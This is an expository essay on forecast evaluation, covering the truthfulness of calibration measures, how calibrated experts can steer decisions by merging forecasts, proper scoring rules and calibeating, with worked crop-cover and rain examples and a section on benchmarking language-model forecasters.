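Someone who acts on a sharp threshold, like the grower in the earlier example, can suffer large losses even when the smooth calibration error or SSCE is low. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, ask whether a measure can be truthful and protect such users. They call a measure decision-theoretic if it limits regret, compared with taking the same action every day, for everyone who takes the forecasts at face value. U-calibration has this property by definition, but it encourages forecasters to exaggerate their uncertainty.

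Suppose the chance of rain is 20% on half the days and 80% on the other half. If the forecaster reports these numbers, it will sometimes rain on slightly more than 20% of the days with a 20% forecast. A user whose threshold for acting is just above 20% may then regret not acting on those days. If the forecaster says 40% and 60% instead, almost certainly no user will have regret, because the observed frequencies are much more extreme than the forecasts. The honest forecaster's U-calibration error is of order √T, while the error from forecasting 40% and 60% is close to zero.

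The grower, who pays $30 to cover a crop and loses $100 if rain falls on an uncovered one, would prefer the honest forecasts. With those, the grower covers the crop only on the 80% days and loses $25 a day on average. With forecasts of 40% and 60%, the grower covers it every day and pays $30 a day. The grower has no regret, because covering the crop every day is better than never covering it. Qiao and Zhao show that scoring a random selection of days does not remove the incentive to misreport.

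They also prove that no measure can be complete, decision-theoretic and truthful all at once. In their example, the chance of rain is always extremely close to 50%. It rises slightly after each wet day and falls slightly after each dry one, and the change halves every day. As a result, the chance was just below some fixed threshold on every wet day and just above it on every dry day. A user with that threshold who followed the true probabilities would make the wrong choice every day, so a decision-theoretic measure has to give the honest forecaster an error of order T. Someone who said 50% every day could get an error of only order √T.

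This example depends on very fine distinctions between probabilities, and the conflict largely disappears if random noise blurs them. Qiao and Zhao propose subsampled step calibration for this noisy setting. The examiner takes a random selection of days, adds up the errors on those with a forecast at or below some cut-off, and chooses the cut-off that gives the largest total. The score is the average of this total over random selections. Honest reporting then scores within a modest factor of the best strategy, and the factor grows only slowly as the noise shrinks. If the days are independent, the factor is constant even without noise.

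### Two bins and a random cut-off

Hartline and colleagues found a complete and sound measure that is exactly truthful, provided the outcomes are independent and the forecaster submits all the forecasts before any results arrive. They call it the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). It uses a cut-off q, drawn at random between 0 and 1, to divide the forecasts into two bins. If r is the reported forecast and a is the outcome, then

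ATB = average over q of (1/T²) · [ (Σ (r − a) where r < q)² + (Σ (r − a) where r ≥ q)² ]

The proof of truthfulness uses the fact that the variances of independent events add up. An honest forecaster's expected squared total error in a bin is the variance of the number of wet days in it, which is the sum of p(1 − p) over those days, where p is a day's true probability of rain. Adding the two bins gives the sum over all days, wherever the cut-off falls, so the forecaster cannot reduce the effect of luck by moving days between bins.

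An ordinary binned measure with squared gaps lacks this property because it divides each bin's squared total by the number of days in the bin. Luck then adds about as much error in a bin of ten days as in a bin of 1,000, so the forecaster benefits from putting every day in the same bin.

For any set of reports, the expected ATB splits into two parts:

expected ATB(r, a) = ATB(r, p) + (1/T²) · Σ p(1 − p)

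ATB(r, p) is the same formula with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes. It is never negative, and it is zero if the forecaster reports the truth. The reports do not affect the other term, so no set of reports can have a lower expected ATB than truthful reports.

Hartline and colleagues describe an apparent conflict between calibration and truthfulness, which ATB avoids because it has to be truthful only for independent days. In the alternating weather, a calibration measure has to give a low error to the constant 50% and to the perfect forecasts, but a high error to the timid forecasts of 75% and 25% halfway between them. For a single event, by contrast, a truthful score always improves as the forecast moves towards the outcome. But a belief halfway between "every day is a coin toss" and "the weather alternates" is uncertainty about which of the two is true. Under that belief,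 one day's weather is evidence about the next, so the days are not independent and ATB does not have to be truthful.

ATB is no longer truthful if the forecaster sees results along the way. In the block example, the misreporting forecaster's ATB is zero at the end of every block, while the honest forecaster's expected ATB is 1/(12T).

### Why no measure works perfectly in sequence

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for forecasts made one at a time, no complete and sound measure is exactly truthful, even if the days are independent. The argument is easiest to follow for a measure that ignores the order of the days. Suppose each of the first n days has an independent 50% chance of rain, and rain is certain on each of the next n.

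There is a 1 in 2ⁿ chance that the first n days will all be dry. If the forecaster stays honest after this history, the record will contain n forecasts of 50%, all followed by dry days, and n forecasts of 100%, all followed by rain, so it will look badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster keeps saying 50% instead, it will rain on exactly half of the days, and the record will look perfectly calibrated. If the records are long enough, a complete and sound measure must give the second one a lower error. A forecaster who lies only after this history therefore has a lower expected error than one who is always honest.

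The general proof also covers measures that depend on the order of the days. It compares two ways of forecasting rain when a fair coin toss decides each day's weather. One forecaster says 50% every day and is calibrated. The other says 100% on every wet day and 50% on every dry day, which is miscalibrated because it never rains on the days given 50%. If the record is long enough, a complete and sound measure gives the second forecaster a higher expected error.

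Gokul and colleagues turn the calibrated record into the miscalibrated one a day at a time, starting with the first day. This raises the expected error overall, so changing at least one day must raise it. Changing that day affects its forecast only if it rains, raising it from 50% to 100%. So after some history, forecasting 50% on a wet day gives a lower expected error than forecasting 100%.

They then choose true probabilities under which this history is possible and rain is certain on the day in question. The honest forecast for that day is 100%, but a forecaster who has seen that history gets a better calibration record by saying 50%.

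The history may be extremely unlikely, so the incentive to lie can be tiny. The proof guarantees a gain of only 4/(T · 2ᵀ) times the difference between the expected errors of the two records. For 20 days, that is about one five-millionth of that difference. Gokul and colleagues also show that the largest possible gain shrinks more slowly than any fixed exponential rate as the record grows.

Measures that come close to this limit exist. Gokul and colleagues construct one from the average smooth calibration error per day:

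error = (smooth calibration error − T^(−α), or 0 if that is negative) + T^(−α) · Brier score

An honest forecaster's smooth calibration error is very unlikely to exceed the tolerance T^(−α), where α is between 0 and 1/2, so their score nearly always depends on the Brier score alone. No strategy can improve on honesty under the Brier score. In a long record, the honest forecaster's expected score is therefore at most 1 + exp(−T^(1−2α)/64) times the lowest expected score any strategy can achieve. A smaller α brings this factor closer to 1 but makes the measure less sensitive to miscalibration. If α is 1/4, the tolerance is still 0.1 after 10,000 forecasts.

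### How little a truthful measure rewards knowledge

Under a truthful measure, a forecaster can't improve their expected score by lying, but some lies may score as well as the truth. Suppose the chance of rain is 25% on one day and 75% on the next. An honest forecaster's expected ATB is (0.1875 + 0.1875)/4 = 0.09375. A forecaster who knows both probabilities but says 50% on both days has exactly the same expected ATB, as Hartline and colleagues show.

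The tie follows from the split of the expected ATB. If every report is the same, all the days fall into one bin wherever the cut-off is. If that report is the average of the true probabilities, the differences r − p add up to zero, so ATB(r, p) is zero, as it is for honest reports. This holds for any number of days. It also holds if the forecaster divides the days into groups and reports each group's average true probability, because days with the same report always fall into the same bin.

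Hartline and colleagues prove a stricter result, that only honest reporting achieves the lowest expected ATB. It applies when the cases are a random sample from a population and the forecaster has to choose, before seeing the sample, a rule for turning the facts of a case into a forecast. A constant forecaster can then report the average probability in the population, but the average in the sample will usually differ slightly, which raises the expected ATB.

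The penalty for always forecasting 50% is small. For a calibrated forecaster in this setting, the expected ATB equals the expected Brier score divided by the number of cases, T. Suppose half the population has a probability of 25% and the other half 75%. The expected Brier score is 0.1875 for the honest forecaster and 0.25 for the constant forecaster, so the difference in expected ATB is 0.0625/T, or 0.0000625 over 1,000 cases.

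A longer record does not make this penalty easier to detect, because the penalty and the effect of luck on ATB both shrink in proportion to 1/T. In this example, the forecaster who always says 50% will have the lower ATB in about half of all long records. The honest forecaster would have the better Brier score more than 99% of the time after 100 cases.

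## How an informed forecaster can steer a reader and stay calibrated

The forecasters in the previous section misreported to improve their records. Other experts care mainly about what people do with a forecast. For example, a financial analyst may earn a commission when a client buys. Such an expert can steer readers towards the action that benefits the expert most and still pass a calibration check, by giving the same forecast for cases the expert knows are different.

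### Renting out covers

Suppose the chance of rain is 80% on half of all days and 20% on the other half. A company that rents out crop covers knows each morning which kind of day it is, and publishes a forecast. Renting a cover costs a grower $60, and rain on an uncovered crop costs $100, so covering the crop makes sense when the chance of rain is 60% or more. (At exactly 60% the grower is indifferent; assume the grower covers.)

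If the company is honest, the grower rents a cover on half of all days. The company can raise this by saying 60% on all of the 80% days and on a randomly chosen half of the 20% days. Over 100 days, the expected record is:

| True chance of rain | Company says | Days | Wet days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 50 | 40 |
| 20% | 60% | 25 | 5 |
| 20% | 20% | 25 | 5 |

It rains on 45 of the 75 days with a 60% forecast and on 5 of the 25 days with a 20% forecast. Both rates match the forecasts, so the calibration error is zero, apart from chance variation. The grower now rents a cover on 75 days instead of 50.

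This is the most the company can achieve with calibrated forecasts. When it forecasts 60%, the chance of rain is 20 percentage points higher than the forecast on an 80% day and 40 points lower on a 20% day. Balancing one 20% day therefore takes two 80% days, so the 50 available 80% days can balance only 25 of the 20% days.

### Which forecasts pass

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies the general version of this problem. Each day an expert who knows the true probabilities sends a forecast to a reader who knows nothing about the weather or the expert's methods. If the calibration error in the record so far is within a set margin, the reader trusts the forecast and takes the action that would be best if it were correct. Otherwise the expert incurs a penalty that day. The margin shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that an honest expert hardly ever fails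 the check in the long run.

An expert merges forecasts by pooling some fraction of the days with each true probability and stating the pool's average probability on each of those days. Jain and Perchet prove that calibrated forecasts must in the long run be a merged version of the truthful ones, and that the expert can produce any merged version that uses finitely many numbers. The result assumes that the pattern of the weather does not change over time and that long-run frequencies are the same in every record.

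In the long run, the frequency of rain on days with a given forecast equals the average true chance of rain on those days. Calibration requires this frequency to equal the forecast, so every forecast must be an average of true chances. Conversely, an expert who groups days by a fixed rule, randomizing where necessary, and forecasts each group's average true chance will be calibrated.

The expert's forecasts can therefore be vaguer than the truth but not more precise. For example, DeGroot and Fienberg's 80/20 forecaster can imitate the 60/40 one. But if the true chance of rain is always 80% or 20%, forecasts of 100% and 0% fail the calibration check, because it sometimes stays dry after a forecast of 100% and sometimes rains after a forecast of 0%.

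An expert might also fail the check occasionally to get better results on the days it passes. Jain and Perchet show that the gain is at most proportional to the number of failures, so a large enough penalty makes this unprofitable. In the cover example, a penalty of about 3.5 times what the company earns from a rental is enough.

### Calibration as a substitute for commitment

The company's strategy is a case of Bayesian persuasion, in which one person decides in advance what information another will receive, to influence their actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate it with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. With an investigation that always revealed the truth,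 the judge would convict 30% of defendants.

The prosecutor can get 60% of defendants convicted by choosing an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The judge knows how the investigation works and still convicts, because an incriminating result means a 50% chance of guilt.

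This works only because the prosecutor is committed to the investigation and has to report its result. A prosecutor who could say anything would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore the claim. Commitment is a strong assumption in many settings, since outsiders often cannot see how an expert produces a forecast.

Jain and Perchet prove that their expert, who makes no commitment, can earn exactly as much in the long run as one who could commit to a rule for turning true probabilities into forecasts. The calibration check takes the place of the commitment by preventing the expert from exaggerating so much that the forecasts lose their value to the expert. If the cover company started saying 60% on every day with a 20% chance of rain, it would rain on only half of the days with that forecast, and the company would fail the check. The grower does not need to know the company's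 rule, or even how often it rains.

A better-informed company can steer the grower further. If it knew for certain each morning whether it would rain, it could forecast a 60% chance of rain on all 50 wet days and on 33 of the 50 dry ones, and rent out covers on 83% of days instead of 75%.

### What the grower loses

A defender of calibration can reply that the grower is no worse off than without the forecasts because, as explained earlier, someone who acts on calibrated forecasts has no regret. Jain and Perchet give the lack of regret as a reason to use calibration as a guide to action.

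The reply is correct, but it compares the grower's results only with what the grower could have done without the company's information. A grower who ignored the forecasts would know only that it rains on half of all days, would never rent a cover, and would lose $50 a day on average. With honest forecasts, the grower would pay $60 for a cover on the 80% days and lose an average of $20 on the others, for an average cost of $40 a day. With the merged forecasts, the average cost is (75 · $60 + 25 · $20)/100 = $50 a day, which is $10 more than with honest forecasts and the same as with none.

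Merging forecasts as described would not help the grower even if the company knew the weather for certain. The grower's average cost would still be $50, while honest forecasts would lower it to $30. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge is in a similar position, because whenever the judge convicts, acquitting would have been just as good.

The loss is different for other readers. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, define the informativeness gap between two sets of forecasts as the most that any reader could gain by using the first instead of the second. To make readers comparable, they consider only decisions in which the outcome changes the payoff of each action by at most one unit. For calibrated forecasts, they give a simple formula:

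gap = 2 · max over t of [S₁(t) − S₂(t)]

Here S(t) is the average amount by which forecasts fall below t, counting forecasts above t as zero. In the cover example, the difference is largest at t = 60%. Half of the honest forecasts are 40 points below this level, so S₁ is 0.20. Only a quarter of the merged forecasts are that far below it, so S₂ is 0.10, and the gap is 0.20. If the unit is $100, some reader loses $20 a day from the merging, twice as much as the grower. The gap in the other direction is zero because no reader does better with the merged forecasts than with the honest ones.

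The company is not an honest forecaster, because it never says 60% on a day when that is its actual estimate. On a third of the days it calls 60%, it believes the chance of rain is 20%, and on the rest it believes the chance is 80%. The company could argue that it has said nothing false, since it rains on 60% of those days, but 60% is the frequency of rain across the whole group, not the company's estimate for any day in it.

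### What an uninformed expert can gain

An uninformed company can also stay calibrated, using the methods of Foster and Vohra, but it cannot count on steering the grower. Jain and Perchet calculate that if the weather follows a stable pattern in which each day depends only on a fixed number of recent days, such an expert can guarantee about the same result as by always stating the base rate. In the cover example the base rate is 50%, which is too low to persuade the grower to rent a cover, so the uninformed company is guaranteed no rentals, while the informed company rents out covers on 75% of days.

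If it rained on 70% of days, the uninformed company could guarantee renting out a cover nearly every day. Against a rainmaker who wanted to ruin its business, however, it could guarantee rentals on only about a quarter of days. The rainmaker could hold it to that by making it rain every day for a quarter of the record and on just under 60% of days in the rest, if the forecasts matched both rates.

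These are minimum guarantees, and a company that worked out the pattern from past weather could do better. Jain and Perchet use the difference between the informed expert's best payoff and the uninformed expert's guarantee as a benchmark for the value of information.

An expert can also steer readers without knowing every true probability. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies a forecaster who has past data but faces too many possible conditions to learn the probability for each. It requires only that forecasts be right on average over the occasions when the reader takes each action. For the grower, the forecasts must be right on average over the days when the grower uses a cover, and separately over the days when the grower doesn't.

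Their method searches a chosen set of forecasting rules for the mixture that best serves the forecaster while nearly passing these checks. The amount of data it needs does not depend on the number of possible conditions. With a single reader, the forecaster does almost as well as one who knew all the probabilities but had to use the same set of rules. The forecaster's purpose can be unselfish, as in their example of a government agency whose farming forecasts encourage growers to plant a wider variety of crops.

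### A platform that profits from vague forecasts

Jain and Perchet apply their model to a financial website that forecasts each day whether the market will be in a good or bad state. The state has a 95% chance of staying the same from one day to the next, so the true chance of a good day is always 95% or 5%. Users who see a vague forecast stay on the site longer, looking for more information until they are 95% sure. The website profits from this time, but it also gains a reputation for precision when its forecasts are far from 50%.

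For some values of these two benefits, the website's best strategy among those that are calibrated is to forecast either 15% or 85%. When the true chance is 5%, it forecasts 15% with probability 8/9 and 85% with probability 1/9. When the true chance is 95%, it does the reverse. On days with a 15% forecast, the chance of a good market is therefore (8/9) · 5% + (1/9) · 95% = 15%, which matches the forecast.

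A user who simply followed the forecasts would be right on 85% of days instead of 95%. The users in the model avoid this loss by doing their own research, and the website's objective is to get them to spend time on it.

The more the website values its reputation, the more precise its forecasts become. If it cared only about reputation, it would report the true 95% and 5%. It would prefer to report 100% and 0%, but those forecasts would fail the calibration check. An expert's interests can therefore make honest reporting the best choice, but a reader cannot tell from a calibrated record alone whether they do.

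### When some miscalibration is allowed

In practice, examiners have to tolerate some calibration error, since luck alone produces it. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, ask what an expert can do if the reader trusts any forecasts whose calibration error stays within a fixed limit. In the cover example, the company would use the allowed error to say 60% on more of the 20% days.

| Company's forecasts | Calibration error | Days with a cover | Grower's average daily cost |
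|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 50% | $40 |
| Merged | 0 | 75% | $50 |
| Best for the company with an allowance of 0.05 | 0.05 | 87.5% | $55 |
| Best for the company with an allowance of 0.10 | 0.10 | 100% | $60 |

With an allowance of 0.10, the company can forecast a 60% chance of rain every day even though it rains on only half the days. Following these forecasts leaves the grower worse off than ignoring them, so the reply that calibrated forecasts do no harm no longer applies. An allowance of 0.10 is not unusually generous, since even Hart's informed forecaster needed about three years of daily forecasts to guarantee an average error that low.

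Feng and Tang also show that if the expert's payoff depends only on the reader's action, there is a best strategy that is calibrated in the middle of the scale. At the two ends, high forecasts may be too high and low ones too low. They suggest that this may explain why neural networks are often overconfident. The comparison is loose, because developers normally train a network with a score that depends on the outcome, which this part of the theory rules out.

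A larger allowance does not always hurt the reader. In one of Feng and Tang's examples, an event's true chance is about 10% in a quarter of cases, 85% in half, and 100% in the rest. The expert wants the reader to take an action that requires a forecast of at least 90%. With no allowance, the expert merges the 85% and 100% cases, which average exactly 90%. The reader then can't tell which cases are certain, and so misses a very profitable action that is safe only in those cases.

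With an allowance of 0.05, the expert can forecast 90% for cases whose true probability is 85% without mixing them with certain ones, which it reports truthfully, and both the expert and the reader gain. With any larger allowance, the expert starts calling some of the 85% cases certain, and a reader who acts on those forecasts suffers a disastrous loss.

### When miscalibration has a price

In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) replace the fixed allowance with a penalty that rises with the gap between a platform's claims and the truth. The penalty represents damage to the platform's reputation. Customers in this model are also less trusting than Jain and Perchet's reader. They cannot see the platform's algorithm, but they understand its incentives and respond accordingly.

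Guo and Shmaya's main illustration is Redfin, an American property website that labelled homes "hot" if they supposedly had at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. They tracked 2,150 hot homes in and around Chicago in March 2018 and found that 53.1% had an accepted offer within two weeks.

If there is no penalty for miscalibration, the platform cannot persuade customers who would not buy without its advice. It would recommend every product, so they would ignore it. If the penalty is large enough, the platform can do as well, or almost as well, as if it had committed to a rule in advance. For penalties in between, customers follow its recommendations only some of the time.

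In the cover example, say the company earns $10 from each rental. Each time it forecasts 60% on another 20% day, it adds 0.4 to its total calibration error. If each unit of error costs the company at least $25, the extra forecast costs it at least $10, so it has no reason to exaggerate beyond the merged forecasts and the grower can always follow them. If a unit costs $12.50, the extra forecast costs only $5. The grower must then limit rentals to half of the 60% days, so that the company expects to gain no more than $5 by exaggerating. The grower's average cost is $50 in both cases, because covering and not covering are equally good at 60%.

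A higher penalty for miscalibration therefore benefits the company without helping the grower. Guo and Shmaya prove that, for a wide class of penalty measures, the most a platform can earn by promoting a product never falls when the penalty rises. They contrast this with earlier models in which the sender has to name the true state, and a high penalty for naming the wrong one forces the sender to reveal everything. A sender penalized only for miscalibration can still withhold information by merging forecasts, because merged forecasts are calibrated and incur no penalty.

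When there are more than two possible states, a platform with little to lose may also make more extreme claims. Exaggeration is easier to detect in such claims, so the platform risks more by exaggerating, and this makes the claims more credible. Guo and Shmaya give the example of Airbnb's "superhosts", who are supposed to cancel fewer than 1% of bookings. Two customers whose superhost bookings had both recently been cancelled would have good reason to doubt the label.

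The result also depends on how the penalty for miscalibration is measured. Under some measures, a small exaggeration brings almost no penalty, so the platform always exaggerates a little and customers learn to discount its claims. Guo and Shmaya see Redfin's 70% as an example.

### Other ways to judge the expert

A reader who ignores the stated numbers and learns from experience what to do after each forecast can be easier to steer. Jain and Perchet consider readers who choose whichever action has worked best so far after the same forecast. Against such readers, the expert can always do at least as well as under a calibration check, and sometimes better.

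In one example, an expert says "low" when the true chance of an event is 20% and "high" when it is 80%, then swaps the two words halfway through the game. The event's cumulative frequency after "low" climbs slowly from 20% towards 50%, so for most of the second half the reader acts as if the chance were between 25% and 50% when it is 80%. The reverse happens after "high". The expert earns about 2.55 per period, compared with 2 under a calibration check. The check would have caught the swap because it requires each number to keep its meaning.

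Some of the stricter tests from earlier sections can expose merged forecasts. If the cover company had an honest rival who said 80% and 20%, the company would fail cross-calibration, because it would rain on only 20% of the days when the company said 60% and the rival said 20%. Without a rival, the grower would have to know which days to check separately. Jain and Perchet leave open which tests would make truthful forecasting the expert's best strategy.

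## What strictly proper scoring rules add, and where they stop

A forecaster who wants only a good score under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, has no reason to report anything but the probabilities they believe. Merging forecasts, as the cover company did in the previous section, does not hurt the result of a calibration check but makes the Brier score worse. How much protection a scoring rule gives depends on what else the forecaster wants and on what the examiner can compare the score with.

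### The cost of a false report

Suppose the true chance of rain is p and the forecaster reports r. With probability p it rains and the Brier loss is (1 − r)². With probability 1 − p it stays dry and the loss is r². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term on the right depends only on the weather, so the forecaster's report can't change it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only if r = p. On a day with an 80% chance of rain, an honest forecaster expects a loss of 0.16, and one who says 60% expects 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. Forecasters rarely know the true chance, but they can do the same calculation with their own belief in place of p, and they minimize their expected loss by reporting that belief.

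The other common strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score. The loss is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of 80% costs 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it doesn't. The expected loss again has two parts:

[−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] + [p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))]

The first bracket depends only on the weather, and the second is zero only if r = p. Bröcker shows that the expected loss under any strictly proper score splits into two such parts, which he calls the entropy and the divergence.

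The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most near 0% and 100%. A forecaster who says 0% when the true chance is 1% adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier loss. The same forecast has an infinite expected loss under the logarithmic score, because the event might happen.

Learning more about the weather lowers an honest forecaster's expected loss. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who knows only that has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. A forecaster who can tell the 80% days from the 20% days has an expected loss of 0.16 on each kind. The improvement of 0.09 is the variance of the true chances, which lie 0.3 above and below the average (0.3² = 0.09). Learning more also lowers the expected loss under every other strictly proper score, because the entropy is a concave function, so its average over several different chances is never higher than its value at the average chance.

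### What merging costs

The cover company knew whether the chance of rain was 80% or 20%, and said 60% on all of the 80% days and half of the 20% days. Its expected Brier loss when it said 60% was 0.16 + 0.2² = 0.20 on an 80% day and 0.16 + 0.4² = 0.32 on a 20% day. On the remaining 20% days it told the truth, and its expected loss was 0.16. The average over these 50, 25 and 25 days is 0.22.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
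|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful (80% and 20%) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Merged (60% and 20%) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Base rate (50% every day) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

If an examiner had truthful forecasts for the same days, they could detect the difference quickly. The daily gap between the two Brier losses averages 0.06, with a standard deviation of about 0.20. After 47 days, the expected gap is two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. About half of 47-day records would show a gap at least that large, and after 187 days about 98% would.

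Usually nobody has the truthful forecasts, so the examiner sees only a calibrated company with a Brier score of 0.22, which is better than the base rate's 0.25 and looks like moderate skill. An honest forecaster with poorer instruments could produce exactly the same record, and no score calculated from the forecasts and the weather could then distinguish the two. For example, if the forecaster's instruments identified half of the 20% days but could not tell the other half from the 80% days, the forecaster would say 20% on the days identified and 60% on all the others.

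Paying the company by its score could stop the merging if enough money were at stake. Forecasting 60% on a day when the chance is 20% adds 0.16 to the expected Brier loss. If the company earns $10 from each rental, it makes more money by being honest only if each point of Brier loss costs it more than $62.50. The examiner has to know roughly what the company earns from a rental to set the payment.

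When the gain from lying rises gradually with the forecast, no score-based payment, however large, entirely removes the incentive to lie. The average penalty grows with the square of the lie, so small lies add little to it. Suppose an analyst earns an extra 10 cents for every percentage point in the forecast and loses $100 for each full point of Brier loss. Adding five percentage points to an honest forecast earns 50 cents and raises the average penalty by 25 cents. Doubling the penalty would halve the most profitable exaggeration but not eliminate it.

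### Calibeating

The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and the refinement. An outsider who knows nothing about the weather can remove the calibration error by waiting for each forecast, then announcing how often it has rained on earlier days with that same forecast. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating", which means beating a forecaster's Brier score by the amount of the forecaster's calibration error.

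The timid forecaster in the alternating weather says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one, for a Brier score of 0.0625. An outsider with no record yet might say 50% the first time each number comes up. From then on, the outsider says 100% whenever the forecaster says 75%, because it has always rained after that forecast, and 0% whenever the forecaster says 25%, because it never has. These forecasts are right every time, and after 100 days the outsider's Brier score is 0.005.

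With hindsight, the correction is easy, because the examiner can replace each forecast with its final frequency. Foster and Hart's contribution is to show that past frequencies work almost as well, even if the weather and the forecasts come from an adversary. The i-th time a forecast comes up, using the past average instead of the final one adds at most 1/i to the total loss. Over 100 uses of the same forecast, this comes to at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. For a forecaster who uses N different numbers over t days, the outsider's Brier score exceeds the forecaster's refinement by at most

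(N/t) · (ln(t/N) + 1)

With 11 possible forecasts, this is 0.061 after 1,000 days and less than 0.009 after 10,000. No method can guarantee an excess that shrinks faster than (ln t)/t. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) explains why by proving that calibeating is as hard as a standard machine-learning problem, in which a learner tries to do nearly as well as the best fixed forecast in hindsight. Running a separate learner for each number the forecaster uses solves calibeating.

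If anyone can remove the calibration error with a tally sheet, a forecaster's expertise must lie in how they sort days into groups.

Calibeating cannot undo merging. It rains on 60% of the days when the cover company says 60%, so the outsider would also say 60%. A second forecaster may help, because the outsider can keep a separate tally for each pair of forecasts. In the section on stronger tests, one forecaster watches only the barometer and the other only the wind. Each says 70% or 30% and has a Brier score of 0.21. Tallying by pair separates the days into groups where it rains 90%, 50% or 10% of the time, which lowers the outsider's score to about 0.17 in the long run.

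The outsider's own forecasts need not be calibrated, so a second outsider might calibeat the first. Foster and Hart avoid this with a randomised method that calibeats the original forecaster and is itself calibrated. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon, 2024) presents a related method for correcting existing forecasting models. In the long run, it matches the score of the best model available and guarantees calibration. In the paper's tests, it improved both calibration and the decisions that energy system operators would base on the forecasts.

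### Calibeating under other scores

These results are about the Brier score, but someone acting on the forecasts may have different gains and losses. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart ask whether the guarantees also hold for every bounded proper score, meaning one whose losses have a fixed limit. They show that if the squared calibration error approaches zero, so does the calibration error under any such score.

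Whether one forecaster calibeats another can depend on which strictly proper scoring rule is used. Suppose it rains on five of ten days. One forecaster says 80% five times and 20% five times. The other says 50% six times, 100% twice and 0% twice. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, and so calibeats the first. Under the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, the first forecaster is very slightly ahead.

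Announcing past frequencies still works for every proper score that changes gradually with the forecast, but it can fail badly for a user who acts on a sharp threshold. Suppose dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one, and the original forecaster says the same thing every day. The outsider then announces the overall frequency of rain so far, or 50% on the first day, when there is no record. This forecast is exactly 50% before each dry day and below 50% before each wet day, though it gets closer over time. A user who bets on rain whenever the forecast is at least 50% loses every bet, whereas a user who always bets on rain wins half the time.

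Foster and Hart solve this by grouping the days by both the original forecast and the outsider's own, and choosing the outsider's forecasts partly at random so that they are calibrated within every group. The outsider then calibeats the original forecaster under all bounded proper scores at once, to within a margin that shrinks as the list of forecasts gets finer.

The logarithmic score is unbounded, so it needs separate treatment. Forecasting a past frequency of 0% would produce an infinite loss the first time it rained, so the outsider has to start each tally with a small positive count. *Calibeating for general proper losses* (2026) uses a single algorithm for the logarithmic score, the Brier score and all scores that change gradually with the forecast. The algorithm's total excess loss over T forecasts grows only in proportion to log T.

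### Question difficulty

A Brier score of 0.22 might be excellent or terrible, depending on the questions. A forecaster who correctly says 50% about coin tosses scores 0.25, while one who says 15% about events that happen 5% of the time gets a lower (better) score of 0.0575, despite overstating the risk threefold.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that the Brier score overemphasises questions with a high base rate. On questions with a 5% base rate, a perfect forecaster can beat a constant forecast of the base rate by only 0.0475, compared with 0.25 on questions with a 50% base rate. In a mixed set of questions, skill at predicting rare events will therefore barely affect the average score.

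Difficulty also changes with time. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tests language models on events traded in prediction markets, points out that an event can be very uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before it happens. A model that forecasts later will score better without being a better forecaster. The researchers therefore compare each model with the market price at the same moment and exclude forecasts made in the last three hours before the event, when access to the latest news matters more than reasoning.

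Another approach is to estimate how hard each question was and correct for it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula behind the rankings on ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

Suppose forecasters typically score 0.25 on a hard question and 0.05 on an easy one, so the average difficulty is 0.15. Someone who scores 0.20 on the hard question gets an adjusted score of 0.10, while someone who scores 0.06 on the easy one gets 0.16, which is worse despite a much better raw score. Since March 2026, ForecastBench has converted the average adjusted score A into an index, 100 · (1 − √A), where higher is better.

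The forecasting platform Metaculus scores forecasters against each other. Its peer score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the forecaster's probability for what happened divided by the geometric mean of the other forecasters' probabilities. If the forecaster gave 80% to what happened and the others' mean was 60%, the peer score is 100 · ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) similarly subtracts the average Brier score on each question from the system's own, so a negative result means the system did better than average. It also sorts questions into easy, medium and hard by how uncertain the systems' combined forecast was, without using the outcome.

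Subtracting the others' score does not weaken the incentive for honesty, because a forecaster's own report cannot change that score. But the result depends on how much the others know. The cover company's merged forecasts score 0.03 better than rivals who know only the base rate, and 0.06 worse than a rival who can tell the 80% days from the 20% days and reports those probabilities.

### Honesty and knowledge

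A strictly proper score rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, however little they know. A newcomer who knows only the base rate and honestly reports it gets the best expected score available to someone with that information. An honest forecaster with a mistaken belief can do worse. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the chance of rain is 90% when it is 60% has an expected loss of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, whereas always saying 50% would give a loss of 0.25.

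A better score is therefore not evidence of greater honesty. The dishonest cover company, at 0.22, beats the honest newcomer, at 0.25, because its forecasts are more informative even though it hides part of what it knows.

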